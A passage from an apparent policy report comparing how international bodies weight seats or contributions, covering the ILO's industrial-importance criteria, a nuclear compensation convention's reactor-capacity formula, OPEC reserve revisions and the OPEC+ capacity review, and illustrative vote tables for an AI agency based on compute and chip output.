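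India scored 252 over all seven criteria and came eighth, ahead of Switzerland with 214. Most of India's points came from its industrial workers (123) and railways (92). If the committee had used only the four totals, with the same weights, India would have come fourth and Belgium thirteenth. On the three relative measures alone, Belgium would have come first and India seventeenth of 18.

The Indian delegation attacked the relative measures by imagining a tiny state in the garden of the Palais des Nations, with two inhabitants, one of them an industrial worker, and barely enough room for a railway. It claimed that this state would rank fourth in the world. The claim is arithmetically correct, because a state that led on all three relative measures would score 300 without any significant industry, and Canada, in fourth place, had 291.

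India's place also depended on how the statisticians combined the criteria. Adding up each state's ranks instead of its scores put India eleventh, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands. Britain's merchant fleet was so large that nearly all the other states' fleet scores were close together. The Dutch fleet was almost ten times the size of India's and ranked nine places higher, but it scored only nine points more before weighting.

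The Council settled the matter in September 1922 by giving seats to India and Canada in place of Switzerland and Denmark. Politics clearly played a part. India had threatened to cut its contribution to the League, and Britain argued India's case in the Council. The French representative gave way, remarking that the man in the street would think India a greater industrial state than Sweden. But the Council's eight states were also the top eight by score, so it could use the statistics to defend its list.

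Weighted votes would have made the dispute less intense. With a fixed number of seats, a state just below the cut-off gets none, so a new definition of "worker" or a different way of adding up could decide whether a state got a seat. Under a proportional formula, the same change would have moved a few votes.

### From horsepower to GDP

Before the Council decided, the Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed dropping machinery from the criteria. He wanted to count workers in need of protection and three flows: migration, the value of a country's net production and the value of its trade. He also wanted to include four matching ratios.

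A joint committee of the ILO and the League called Gini's system the most scientific in principle but kept the old criteria because governments could not supply the figures. India's government said it could not accurately calculate the value of the country's production. National production, unlike trade, left no customs records, and engines and railway lines were easier to count.

The old criteria lasted until 1934, when the United States and the Soviet Union joined. Both clearly belonged among the top eight, so two states had to leave. According to Gretschaninow, new calculations with the 1922 criteria showed that these should be India and Italy. Removing Italy, a great power with a permanent seat on the League's Council, was politically unthinkable, so ILO officials replaced the criteria with four new ones:

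- the scale of contributions to the League
- a German research institute's table of industrial importance, based on industrial workers, motive power and the value of industrial production
- the value of foreign trade
- the total working population

All four were totals, and horsepower remained only as one component of the institute's table. India rose to fifth place, Italy kept its seat, and Belgium fell to thirteenth. Belgium and Canada lost their seats in January 1935 by 24 votes to one, with Canada voting against.

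Officials had a fair objection to the old criteria, which ignored agriculture even though the Permanent Court of International Justice had placed it within the ILO's remit in 1922. But they tolerated this defect for 12 years and acted only when the old criteria gave an unwelcome result. Gretschaninow concluded that they had designed the new criteria to produce a different list. He proposed that independent experts write the criteria without regard to any particular case, and that another body apply them.

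The organisation revised its measures several more times and in 1983 adopted nominal gross domestic product, the value of a year's output at current prices. It had moved from a mixture dominated by stocks to a single flow that governments by then calculated routinely, and had dropped the relative measures that India objected to. According to *Who Decides?* (2019), ten states now hold such seats, including India, China and Brazil.

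### Counting reactors by their heat

The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) uses a much simpler measure. A state's installed capacity is the total thermal power of the reactors on its territory, with one unit for each megawatt. Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, and a large power station turns only about a third of it into electricity. Each reactor is counted at the maximum thermal power authorised by the national authorities. Reactors count towards the country where they stand, whoever owns them, so owners cannot move capacity between countries on paper the way shipowners can move tonnage.

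The country where an accident happens must first make at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs) available for compensation. An SDR is a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund defines. The UK government (2025), in a memorandum on the convention, planned to meet this requirement through its existing minimum liability of €700 million for operators. If the damage exceeds the first amount, all the member states contribute to a second fund:

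contribution = 300 SDRs × the state's units + the state's share of the members' UN rates × 10% × (300 SDRs × all members' units)

A state's UN rate is its percentage share of the United Nations budget, which broadly reflects its ability to pay. Ten-elevenths of the fund depends on states' reactors and one-eleventh on their UN rates. States that have no reactors and are assessed at the minimum UN rate pay nothing.

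In a hypothetical example, a country has ten reactors, each licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat, and a UN rate of 2%. The members together have 400,000 units, and their UN rates add up to 40%.

| Step | Calculation | Million SDRs |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity part | 30,000 × 300 | 9.0 |
| Amount divided by UN rates | 10% × 400,000 × 300 | 12.0 |
| The country's share of that amount | 12.0 × 2 ÷ 40 | 0.6 |
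| Contribution | 9.0 + 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Ceiling | (2% + 8%) × 132 | 13.2 |

The ceiling limits each state's contribution to a share of the total equal to its UN rate plus eight percentage points. The total here is 132 million SDRs. The ceiling would not affect this country, but it would greatly reduce the contribution of a dominant nuclear state. If another member had 300,000 of the 400,000 units and a UN rate of 22%, it would owe 96.6 million SDRs under the formula, and the ceiling would cut that to 39.6 million. The convention does not require other members to cover the difference, so the fund would shrink to 75 million. The ceiling does not apply to the country where the accident happens, and it rises in steps once the members' total capacity reaches 625,000 units.

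The convention could enter into force only when at least five states with a combined 400,000 units or more had joined. That capacity corresponds to a fund of 132 million SDRs before any ceilings, so the threshold also ensured a reasonably large fund. The five-state minimum prevented one or two big nuclear powers from starting the scheme alone. Like the million-ton threshold in the 1948 maritime convention, the 400,000-unit threshold is fixed, so it becomes harder to reach if countries close reactors. Enough states had joined by 6 June 2017, when the convention took effect for Canada, according to Canada Treaty Series' *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2018).

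### Why capacity rather than electricity

The negotiators chose to charge states for their reactors' capacity rather than for the electricity generated, which is a flow. The convention doesn't explain why, but its purpose suggests that they wanted a measure of potential harm. A reactor licensed to produce more heat can split more atoms, and so build up more of the radioactive material that an accident might release. A more efficient turbine would increase the electricity from the same reactor without making an accident any worse.

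The rules on idle and closed reactors fit this explanation. A reactor counts from the day its operator first loads fuel, even before it generates any power. It stops counting only when the operator has permanently removed all the fuel from the core and stored it safely. If the invented country shut down all ten reactors for a year of safety checks, it would still owe 9.6 million SDRs. If the charge were based on that year's generation instead, the country would owe only the 0.6 million that depends on its UN rate, although its reactors would still be full of radioactive fuel.

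That could seem unfair to a country that pays to maintain idle reactors and earns nothing from them. The objection would be strong if the contributions were a tax on the benefits of nuclear power, but it is weaker if they work like insurance, with members paying according to the risk they bring.

Capacity is still a rough measure of that risk. The formula treats a modern reactor in a remote area the same as an old one beside a city. It also gives ten small reactors the same weight as one reactor ten times as large, although the worst accident at a small reactor would probably be less severe. Spent fuel adds nothing to a state's contribution once it has left the reactor, even though the convention also covers accidents at storage sites and reprocessing plants. Members can extend the formula to other installations by a simplified procedure, but only if every member accepts the change.

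Capacity is also fairly easy for governments to check. The figure is in each reactor's licence and stays the same until the authorities change the licence. Each state gives the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, a list of its reactors and must report a new one at least three months before nuclear material enters it. The agency circulates the list every year. Other states have three months to object to an entry, and unresolved disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

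A state that wanted to cheat would understate its capacity, because a higher figure brings a larger bill and no extra votes. A large, 3,000-megawatt reactor adds about 900,000 SDRs to the state's contribution, payable only after a serious accident. A government could reduce the bill by licensing the reactor for less heat, but the operator would have to run it at lower power and sell less electricity. For most governments, the lost electricity would cost far more than the saving. If capacity earned votes instead, a government might be tempted to authorise more power than its reactors ever used, and the licence alone would no longer be a reliable check.

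## Oil reserves and production capacity when entitlements depend on them

In the coffee, timber and wine councils, an extra vote is worth too little to tempt a government to inflate its figures. Governments have much more to gain in the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Each member has one vote, but members also negotiate production quotas, and a larger quota allows a country to sell more oil. In the 1980s, when larger reserves could strengthen a claim to a larger quota, several members reported enormous increases in their reserves.

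### Reserves in the quota talks

OPEC began setting national quotas in 1982 to hold up the price of oil after demand for its members' oil had fallen. It had no fixed formula like the one in the timber agreement, so each government could argue for the criteria that suited it. A country with large fields and few people could cite its reserves or production capacity, while a populous country could cite its need for revenue. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data*, a country's reserves partly determined its quota at the time.

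Proven reserves are the oil that a country can expect to extract from known fields with existing methods and at current prices. Nobody can measure this stock directly, so engineers estimate how much oil the rock contains and multiply it by a recovery factor, the share they expect to bring to the surface. If a country has 200 billion barrels underground, raising the recovery factor from 25% to 40% increases its reserves from 50 billion barrels to 80 billion without any new discovery. The published total would not show whether the change came from better engineering or a minister's instruction.

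A government also paid nothing for declaring more oil, whereas timber producers owe dues on the votes they hold for their forests.

### The revisions of the 1980s

The table compares the increases in the Oil & Gas Journal article with two other sets of figures. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* uses data from the US Energy Information Administration. EnergyAI's *OPEC Annual Statistical Bulletin* is an unofficial compilation of OPEC's own statistics. It places the four Middle Eastern increases in the late 1980s without giving exact years. All amounts are in billions of barrels.

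| Country | Oil & Gas Journal | The Geography of Transport Systems | EnergyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | +26 (1984) | +26 (1985) | +25 |
| United Arab Emirates | +64 (1986) | 1988, no amount | +65 |
| Iran | +34 (1986) | 1988, no amount | – |
| Iraq | +28 (1987) | +53, from 47 to 100 (1988) | +35 |
| Saudi Arabia | +85 (1988) | +88 (1990) | +89 |
| Venezuela | – | – | 80 (2004) to 303 (2014) |

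The 1988 dates for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Iran come from The Geography of Transport Systems' *Major Crude Oil Reserves, 2000-2020*. Venezuela made its largest revision two decades after the others, when it reclassified the heavy oil in its Orinoco region as reserves.

In the first column, the five Middle Eastern countries added 237 billion barrels between 1984 and 1988, almost as much as Saudi Arabia's entire declared reserves today. The increases are close in size in both columns, except for Iraq's, but their dates differ by a year or two, probably in part because some tables give reserves at the start of a year and others at the end. The earlier date is more likely for Saudi Arabia, because Oil & Gas Journal's *MOST OPEC NATIONS LOG OUTPUT GAINS IN 1990* reports that OPEC's total reserves rose by only 1.97 billion barrels in 1990, too little to include a Saudi increase of 88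 billion. In both columns, Kuwait raised its declared reserves first and Saudi Arabia last.

### Padding or correction

Many writers conclude that governments inflated their reserve figures to get larger quotas. The Geography of Transport Systems notes that no one had found significant new fields and that oil prices were falling, which should have reduced reserves by making some oil uneconomic to extract. Kuwait had been reporting a gradual decline before its sudden increase. The same site describes that increase as "solely designed" to raise Kuwait's quota, a stronger claim than the evidence can support. Oil & Gas Journal more cautiously calls the quota motive one of the explanations.

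The rival explanation is that the earlier figures were too low. Foreign companies had run most of these fields until governments took control, largely in the 1970s. A company needed to prove only enough oil to plan its next few decades of production, and a higher estimate might have encouraged the host government to demand more output or better terms. On this account, the national companies inherited cautious figures and corrected them without needing new discoveries, because the extra oil was in known fields.

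The timing of the revisions fits poorly with this second account. The five countries had different fields and had taken control of them at different dates, so independent corrections should have been spread over many years, but they came within about four years, soon after quotas began. Competition could explain the clustering, because once Kuwait had revised its figure, its neighbours risked losing quota share if they kept theirs.

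But the timing only helps explain why governments published new figures when they did, and cannot show that the figures were wrong. A ministry might have had a sound, higher estimate for years and published it only when it had something to gain, in which case both explanations would be true.

Later production is a better test, at least for the UAE. Its declared reserves were 97.8 billion barrels at the start of 2011, according to Emirates 24/7. Subtracting the increase of 64 billion suggests an earlier figure of about 34 billion. Producing 2.3 million barrels a day would have used that up in the 40 years since 1986, and the UAE has probably averaged at least that rate. Yet in 2026 it was producing more than ever. Discoveries since 1986 may account for some of that oil, but the old figure was very probably too low. The true figure could lie anywhere between 34 billion and 97.8 billion.

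The same test is not yet possible for Iraq. Iraq would have had to produce an average of about 3.4 million barrels a day since 1988 to use up its old reserves of 47 billion barrels, and wars and sanctions kept its output well below that.

Reserves that stay level despite production give another reason to doubt the declared figures. Emirates 24/7 reported that Saudi Arabia's reserves were 264.5 billion barrels at the start of both 2010 and 2011, and that those of Kuwait and the UAE were also unchanged. Saudi Arabia pumps roughly 3 billion barrels a year, so it would have needed to add almost exactly that amount to stay level. Updated recovery factors could produce one such match by chance, but three in one year suggest that the ministries repeated the previous year's figures.

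Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* describes how Iraq raised its reserves estimate from 115 billion barrels to 143 billion in 2010. Iraq had no quota then, but other OPEC members were likely to want it to accept one as its production grew. International companies were developing its fields, so it may have had new data. Within days, Iran raised its own estimate from 138 billion to 150 billion, and such a quick response is harder to explain by engineering.

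Large revisions also happen for reasons other than quotas. Venezuela's reserves nearly quadrupled after 2004 because it counted a different kind of oil, and Iran's, by EnergyAI's figures, rose from 93 billion barrels in 1999 to 209 billion in 2022 through revisions and discoveries. Quotas probably determined when governments revised their reserves in the 1980s, and at least some of the added oil was real, though how much was padding is still unknown.

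### The OPEC+ capacity assessment

OPEC now sets quotas with Russia, Kazakhstan and other producers in the OPEC+ alliance. Ministers calculate each country's quota from a production figure called its baseline. Until now these baselines have been a mix of historical figures, which frustrated countries that had since expanded. Countries with declining fields had an interest in keeping the old figures. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it wanted.

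The alliance had already asked three consultancies, IHS, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy, to assess members' capacities for 2025, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq caught in OPEC+ tug-of-war as production capacity debate heats up*. Ministers ordered a new mechanism in May 2025 and approved it on 30 November, as Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reported. It measures maximum sustainable capacity, the average daily amount of crude oil a country can bring into production within 90 days and sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance.

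Although capacity is expressed in barrels a day, like a flow, it is a measure of installed equipment, like horsepower and reactor capacity.

Bousso (2025), in *New OPEC+ quotas ignite spending surge*, described the intended steps:

1. Outside consultants review each country's oilfields and infrastructure.
2. Ministers approve the capacities, which become the baselines.
3. Each member's quota is the same percentage of its capacity.
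4. The alliance repeats the assessment every year.

A US firm, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, was to assess the maximum production capacity of 19 of the 22 countries then in OPEC+. US sanctions prevented it from assessing the other three, Russia, Venezuela and Iran. A non-US firm was to assess Russia and Venezuela. This was presumably Shri Chandra Energy & Data Processing, which OPEC's secretary-general named alongside DeGolyer in Interfax's *Альянс ОПЕК+ завершил оценку максимальных мощностей по добыче стран-участниц*.

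Argus reported that Iran's baseline would be its average production from August to October 2026, as estimated by the outside sources OPEC uses to monitor output, but DeGolyer and MacNaughton's *OPEC+ keeps output increase on hold, approves new quota system* (2025) refers to domestic figures. If Argus is right, Iran's baseline depends on a flow measured while Iran was at war with the United States, when its capacity could be much higher than its output.

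Saudi Arabia's energy minister said the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning in exploration and production. Bousso expected a wave of such investment, especially by wealthy Gulf producers with low costs. In the 1980s, by contrast, a government could improve its case by reporting larger reserves. Some of the new investment could still be wasted. If quotas were 90% of capacity, a country that wanted to sell another 100,000 barrels a day would have to build capacity for about 111,000 and leave about 11,000 idle. If every member expanded at the same rate while demand stayed flat, they would all have spent money and ended up with the same quotas.

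### Iraq's objection

The consultants were due to finish by September 2026, but the review was delayed because the war in the Middle East had interrupted projects to expand capacity and some countries had not submitted their data, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ delays oil capacity review after Iran war disrupts expansion plans*. The UAE, which had long wanted a higher quota, had already left the alliance in May. It might have gained a great deal from the new system, because in 2024 it claimed a capacity of 4.85 million barrels a day, almost 2 million more than its production target.

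OPEC announced on 16 November 2026 that the assessment was complete. It has not published the national results, but a few governments have commented on theirs. An Iraqi government spokesman put his country's assessed capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). Iraq says the figure is too low.

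The next table shows why the difference matters to Iraq. It assumes quotas at 90% of capacity, which is roughly the ratio of Iraq's present quota, 4.431 million, to its assessed capacity.

| Estimate of Iraq's capacity | Million barrels a day | Quota at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency | 4.87 | 4.38 |
| OPEC's consultants | 4.92 | 4.43 |
| Iraqi oil minister's letter to OPEC | 5.2 | 4.68 |
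| Iraq's higher request | about 6 | about 5.4 |

Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* describes the minister's letter, and UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise its oil capacity assessment* describes the higher request. Even the minister's lower figure would add about 250,000 barrels a day to Iraq's quota. At $60 a barrel, that would be worth $5.5 billion a year if Iraq could sell the oil without lowering the price.

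The International Energy Agency's estimate is within about 1% of the consultants' figure, so Iraq has the weaker case on the published numbers. A deputy prime minister nevertheless said on 30 November that Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota to 5.9 million* (2026). That is more than the oil minister had said the country could produce.

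Kazakhstan, whose October output was about 8% above its quota, also asked for a higher assessment. Nigeria was satisfied with its assessment, which its oil minister said was above its current quota of 1.5 million barrels a day, according to Financial Watch's *OPEC Assesses Nigeria’s Oil Capacity Above Current Quota* (2026). Russia may have the most to lose. It produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*.

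On 29 November, ministers endorsed the assessment "as a reference" for the 2027 baselines and gave dissatisfied members until the end of March to talk to the consultants, according to the statement quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026). They postponed the decision on production levels to 6 June 2027, or earlier if market conditions permit. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) treated the meeting as a failure and reported that Iraq had held up the assessment. "Failure" better describes the practical outcome, since ministers approved a method of setting quotas but no new quotas. Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said that approval of the capacities themselves would come in June.

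Iraq had threatened earlier in the year to leave OPEC. After the meeting, Reuters reported that Iraq was again considering suspension or withdrawal, but the oil ministry denied this and called its objection "purely technical", according to Srivastava in *Iraq Denies OPEC Exit Plan Amid Saudi Arabia Quota Dispute*. With the UAE gone, the other members have good reason to avoid losing Iraq, which gives Iraq bargaining power unrelated to its reserves or production capacity.

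The alliance may soon need reliable figures to make production cuts. Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027* gives Rystad Energy's forecast for the 17 countries with quotas. In the first quarter of 2027, their combined target will be 34.45 million barrels a day, but they will produce only about 32.3 million, and the market will need 28.5 million from them. Ministers could therefore cut the targets by 2 million barrels a day without reducing production, if the cuts fell on countries already producing below their targets. Baselines close to real capacity would make it harder to cut targets without cutting production.

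### Why capacity is easier to test

It took about 40 years of production to show that the UAE's old reserves figure was probably too low, and the new figure is still unconfirmed. A capacity claim can be tested sooner because it covers what a country can produce within 90 days and sustain for a year. If Iraq says it can produce 5.2 million barrels a day, the other members could in principle let it try. They would know within 15 months whether the claim was right, and outsiders could check the result against tanker movements and refinery purchases.

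OPEC+ has not tested its members' capacity by having them produce at full output, because a country doing so would exceed its quota and might depress the price. Instead, independent consultants estimate capacity from field data, much of which comes from the governments themselves. They also consider planned drilling and new projects, so part of the result is a forecast. The independent review is still a safeguard, and PE Media Network's *opec set to strengthen its hand* describes it as a way to stop members from reporting inflated figures. Consultants could in principle audit reserves in the same way, but it would take decades of production to prove them wrong.

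Governments also have a reason to produce more while their capacity is being assessed. Iraq reported October output of almost 4.9 million barrels a day, while OPEC's outside sources estimated 4.491 million. A country that exceeds its quota would normally want to report less than outsiders estimate, but Iraq reported about 400,000 barrels a day more. Iraq may have better data, but it also had a motive to report a high October figure, which supports its claim to a high capacity.

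War has made the definition harder to apply. Drone strikes near a Russian port in July 2026 stopped tankers from loading Kazakh oil, and Kazakhstan's production fell by about 21%. Its wells could presumably still have produced the oil, but the country could not export it. If the consultants counted only oil that could reach buyers, Kazakhstan's capacity would fall whenever the route closed, but counting the wells alone would credit it with oil that it might be unable to sell for months. Jorge Leon of Rystad Energy expected every country with a shortfall to argue that it was temporary, according to Gulf News' *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*. The 90-day limit should settle some of these arguments once that period has passed.

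The consultations that end in March 2027 will show how well the assessment can withstand pressure from members. Iraq could reasonably get a higher figure by supplying new data about its fields. But if the other members raise its figure without such data to keep it in the group, OPEC+ will have returned to bargaining over a declared number.

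## Installed compute and chip output: how the votes would fall

Engineers can only estimate how much oil is underground, but nearly all AI chips come from a few companies that report their revenue to investors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses those reports and analysts' estimates to work out how much computing capacity the companies have sold. An international AI agency could weight its votes with similar figures, but it would still have to decide who gets the credit when one country designs a chip, another makes it and a third runs it.

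### Units and totals

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The database covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

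The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million were new that year. The capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). At that rate, chipmakers would produce about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the stock would reach about 40 million by year's end. Most of Epoch AI's ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which would put the year's output between 17 and 38 million and the stock between 27 and 60 million.

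Such wide ranges are less of a problem for votes than they seem, because an error that affects every country's estimate by the same proportion leaves the shares unchanged. But the choice of unit does change them. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data. China would therefore have about 180 of 1,000 votes if the agency counted chips and fewer than 100 if it measured computing power.

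Peak operations are also a rough guide to how well a chip runs AI agents, because that depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI has therefore developed an index that estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity grew 2.6 times in 8-bit operations between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but 4.6 times on the index. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the research, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide 50% of the world's 8-bit operations but about 73% of its capacity on the index.

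Under the index, the votes of a country that had only Blackwells would rise by almost half. A country with 10% of the world's 8-bit capacity and no Blackwells would fall from 100 votes to about 54, if its chips were typical of non-Blackwell chips. China is closer to the second case than the United States is, because Washington restricts China's access to the best chips. But the index has weaknesses. In a test with the AI model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 handled only about half the work that the index predicted.

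Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready for installation, which can be some time before they are switched on. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 performs as many 8-bit operations as an H100. With a world stock of 40 million H100 equivalents, those chips would earn about 15 votes if the agency counted deliveries, and none if it counted only chips in operation.

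Counting planned data centres would distort the votes much more. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United Arab Emirates (UAE) 23.1 million H100-equivalents and the ten countries it lists a total of 79 million. That total is more than five times the world's stock in January 2026, so the figures must include unfinished sites. If the agency used these figures, the UAE would have 291 votes and China five. The Federal Reserve (2026) shows existing and planned clusters separately. It omits China from the planned clusters for lack of information and treats its figure for China's existing clusters as a lower bound.

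### Host, owner or user

The simplest rule credits a chip to the country where it operates, as the nuclear convention does with reactors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. An earlier Epoch AI count of large clusters, from May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The two estimates leave 10% to 18% for all other countries, including the European Union, Japan and the Gulf.

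The American share is rising. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received 60–63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Crediting the owner's home country would raise the American share further. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly a quarter belonged to others, such as the American developer xAI and smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of this group, so the American share under this rule could range from 71% to about 95%.

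Smuggled chips could roughly double China's share. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). With a world stock of 15 million, the median would add 44 votes to the roughly 50 China would have for chips its companies bought legally.

In the Gulf states, the country that hosts chips can differ from the country whose companies own them. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) describes a region that supplies land, energy and capital for data centres running on American chips. Two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE were hit in March 2026, during the war. Any chips destroyed there would reduce the UAE's votes under a host rule and the United States' votes under an owner rule.

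Some Gulf-owned compute is also in the United States. Core42, an Emirati company, is expanding a site in New York to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. At the world's average power use in January 2026, 80 megawatts would run about 120,000 H100-equivalents, worth about eight votes with that month's stock of 15 million. An owner rule would give those votes to the UAE. A US rule of July 2026 lets Core42 buy advanced chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027. Core42 might become a US company, which would make it easier to keep that access, though the rule does not define what becoming one involves. If it did restructure, an owner rule would give its votes to the United States, even if all its chips stayed where they were.

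A user rule would credit chips to the country whose companies use them, wherever the chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many customers rent access through the cloud. Most developers of leading AI models also do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

The user rule would probably help China, but how much is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the chips in China and those Chinese companies use remotely total about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That would be 19% of a world stock of 15 million but only 14% of a stock of 20 million, so China's share depends heavily on the date used. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, which excludes foreign cloud services, implies a total of roughly 2 million. The difference of 0.8 million could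 be rented compute, though neither figure is precise enough to show this.

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and also got 2.8 million. The agreement offers only limited support for that figure, because the calculation assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment. The article gives 10% to 30% as the plausible range, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

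The United States already uses a form of user rule in its export controls. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A company with a Chinese ultimate parent also counts as Chinese. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's operations multiplied by the number of bits in each), or about 760 H100s.

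An agency would need a broader definition of "user". If a Japanese hospital uses an American company's model on a server in Malaysia, the user could be the hospital or the model's developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts the developer and covers five of the largest. That is practical for research, but as a voting rule it would give Japan no votes for the AI its hospitals and companies use.

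### Who makes an AI chip

Chip output is harder to credit to one country than installed compute, because several countries contribute to each chip. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) list 137 elements in the AI supply chain and distinguish a company's home country from the country where it produces. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position held by its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov write that "neither connection alone establishes government control."

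Weighting votes by chip fabrication would give almost all of them to Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the most advanced logic wafers, which Taiwan's TSMC makes and from which manufacturers cut the processors. TSMC also has plants abroad, so counting output by company and by location can give different results. China's share is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and it puts Nvidia at just over 60% of the world's capacity. Huawei's share of output should therefore be under 3%.

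**Design.** Crediting chips to the designer's country would move nearly all of Taiwan's credit to the United States, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American. One argument for this is the November rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that factories anywhere now need a US licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless Washington has approved or authorised the designer. Taiwan's factories therefore do not fully control supply, which matters if votes are meant to follow that control.

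South Korea would gain most from a rule that credited component suppliers, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But the components are hard to add together. Epoch AI counts processors and advanced packaging in wafers, and memory in dollars. Negotiators would have to choose weights to combine them, as the wine organisation did for production, vineyards and consumption.

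**Exports.** Customs records worked well for the coffee and timber councils, but here they would give China more votes than Taiwan, even though China makes a tiny share of the advanced chips. This is because the category of AI-related goods is so broad. Allianz Trade estimates, as reported by The Asset, that China has 18% of exports in this category, Taiwan 12%, Hong Kong 11%, Singapore 7%, South Korea 6%, Malaysia 4% and Japan 3%. Atradius valued exports of AI-enabling goods at $3.1 trillion in 2024.

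Narrower customs categories do not solve this. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses a processor category as a stand-in for AI chips, but that category also includes ordinary processors. Hong Kong mostly re-exports goods made elsewhere, so subtracting imports, as the timber formula does, would remove most of its share. It would also leave the United States, which imports far more chips than any other country, with little or nothing.

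Importing and exporting countries also sometimes record different values for the same trade. Juniewicz found, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The comparison exposed a likely smuggling route, but an agency could not use it to determine which figure to use.

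None of these rules gives the European Union many votes. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, but these machines do not count as chip output. Japan would have a similar complaint, since its companies supply much of the equipment and material for chip factories.

### Three illustrative vote tables

The tables below are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume an agency with 20 members and a single pool of 1,000 votes. The European Union counts as one member, as it does in the coffee council. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are separate members, and there are eleven others.

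For installed compute, the host shares are 72% for the United States and 10% for China. The division of the remaining 18% is an assumption: 5% for the European Union, 3% for the Gulf, 2% each for Japan and South Korea, 1% for Taiwan and 5% for the others. For output, the place of fabrication gets the credit, with 97% for Taiwan and 3% for China. The third column follows the timber formula:

votes = 20 + 300 × share of installed compute + 300 × share of chip output

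| Member | All by stock | All by flow | 400/300/300 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 720 | 0 | 236 |
| China | 100 | 30 | 59 |
| Taiwan | 10 | 970 | 314 |
| South Korea | 20 | 0 | 26 |
| Japan | 20 | 0 | 26 |
| European Union | 50 | 0 | 35 |
| Three Gulf states | 30 | 0 | 69 |
| Eleven others | 50 | 0 | 235 |

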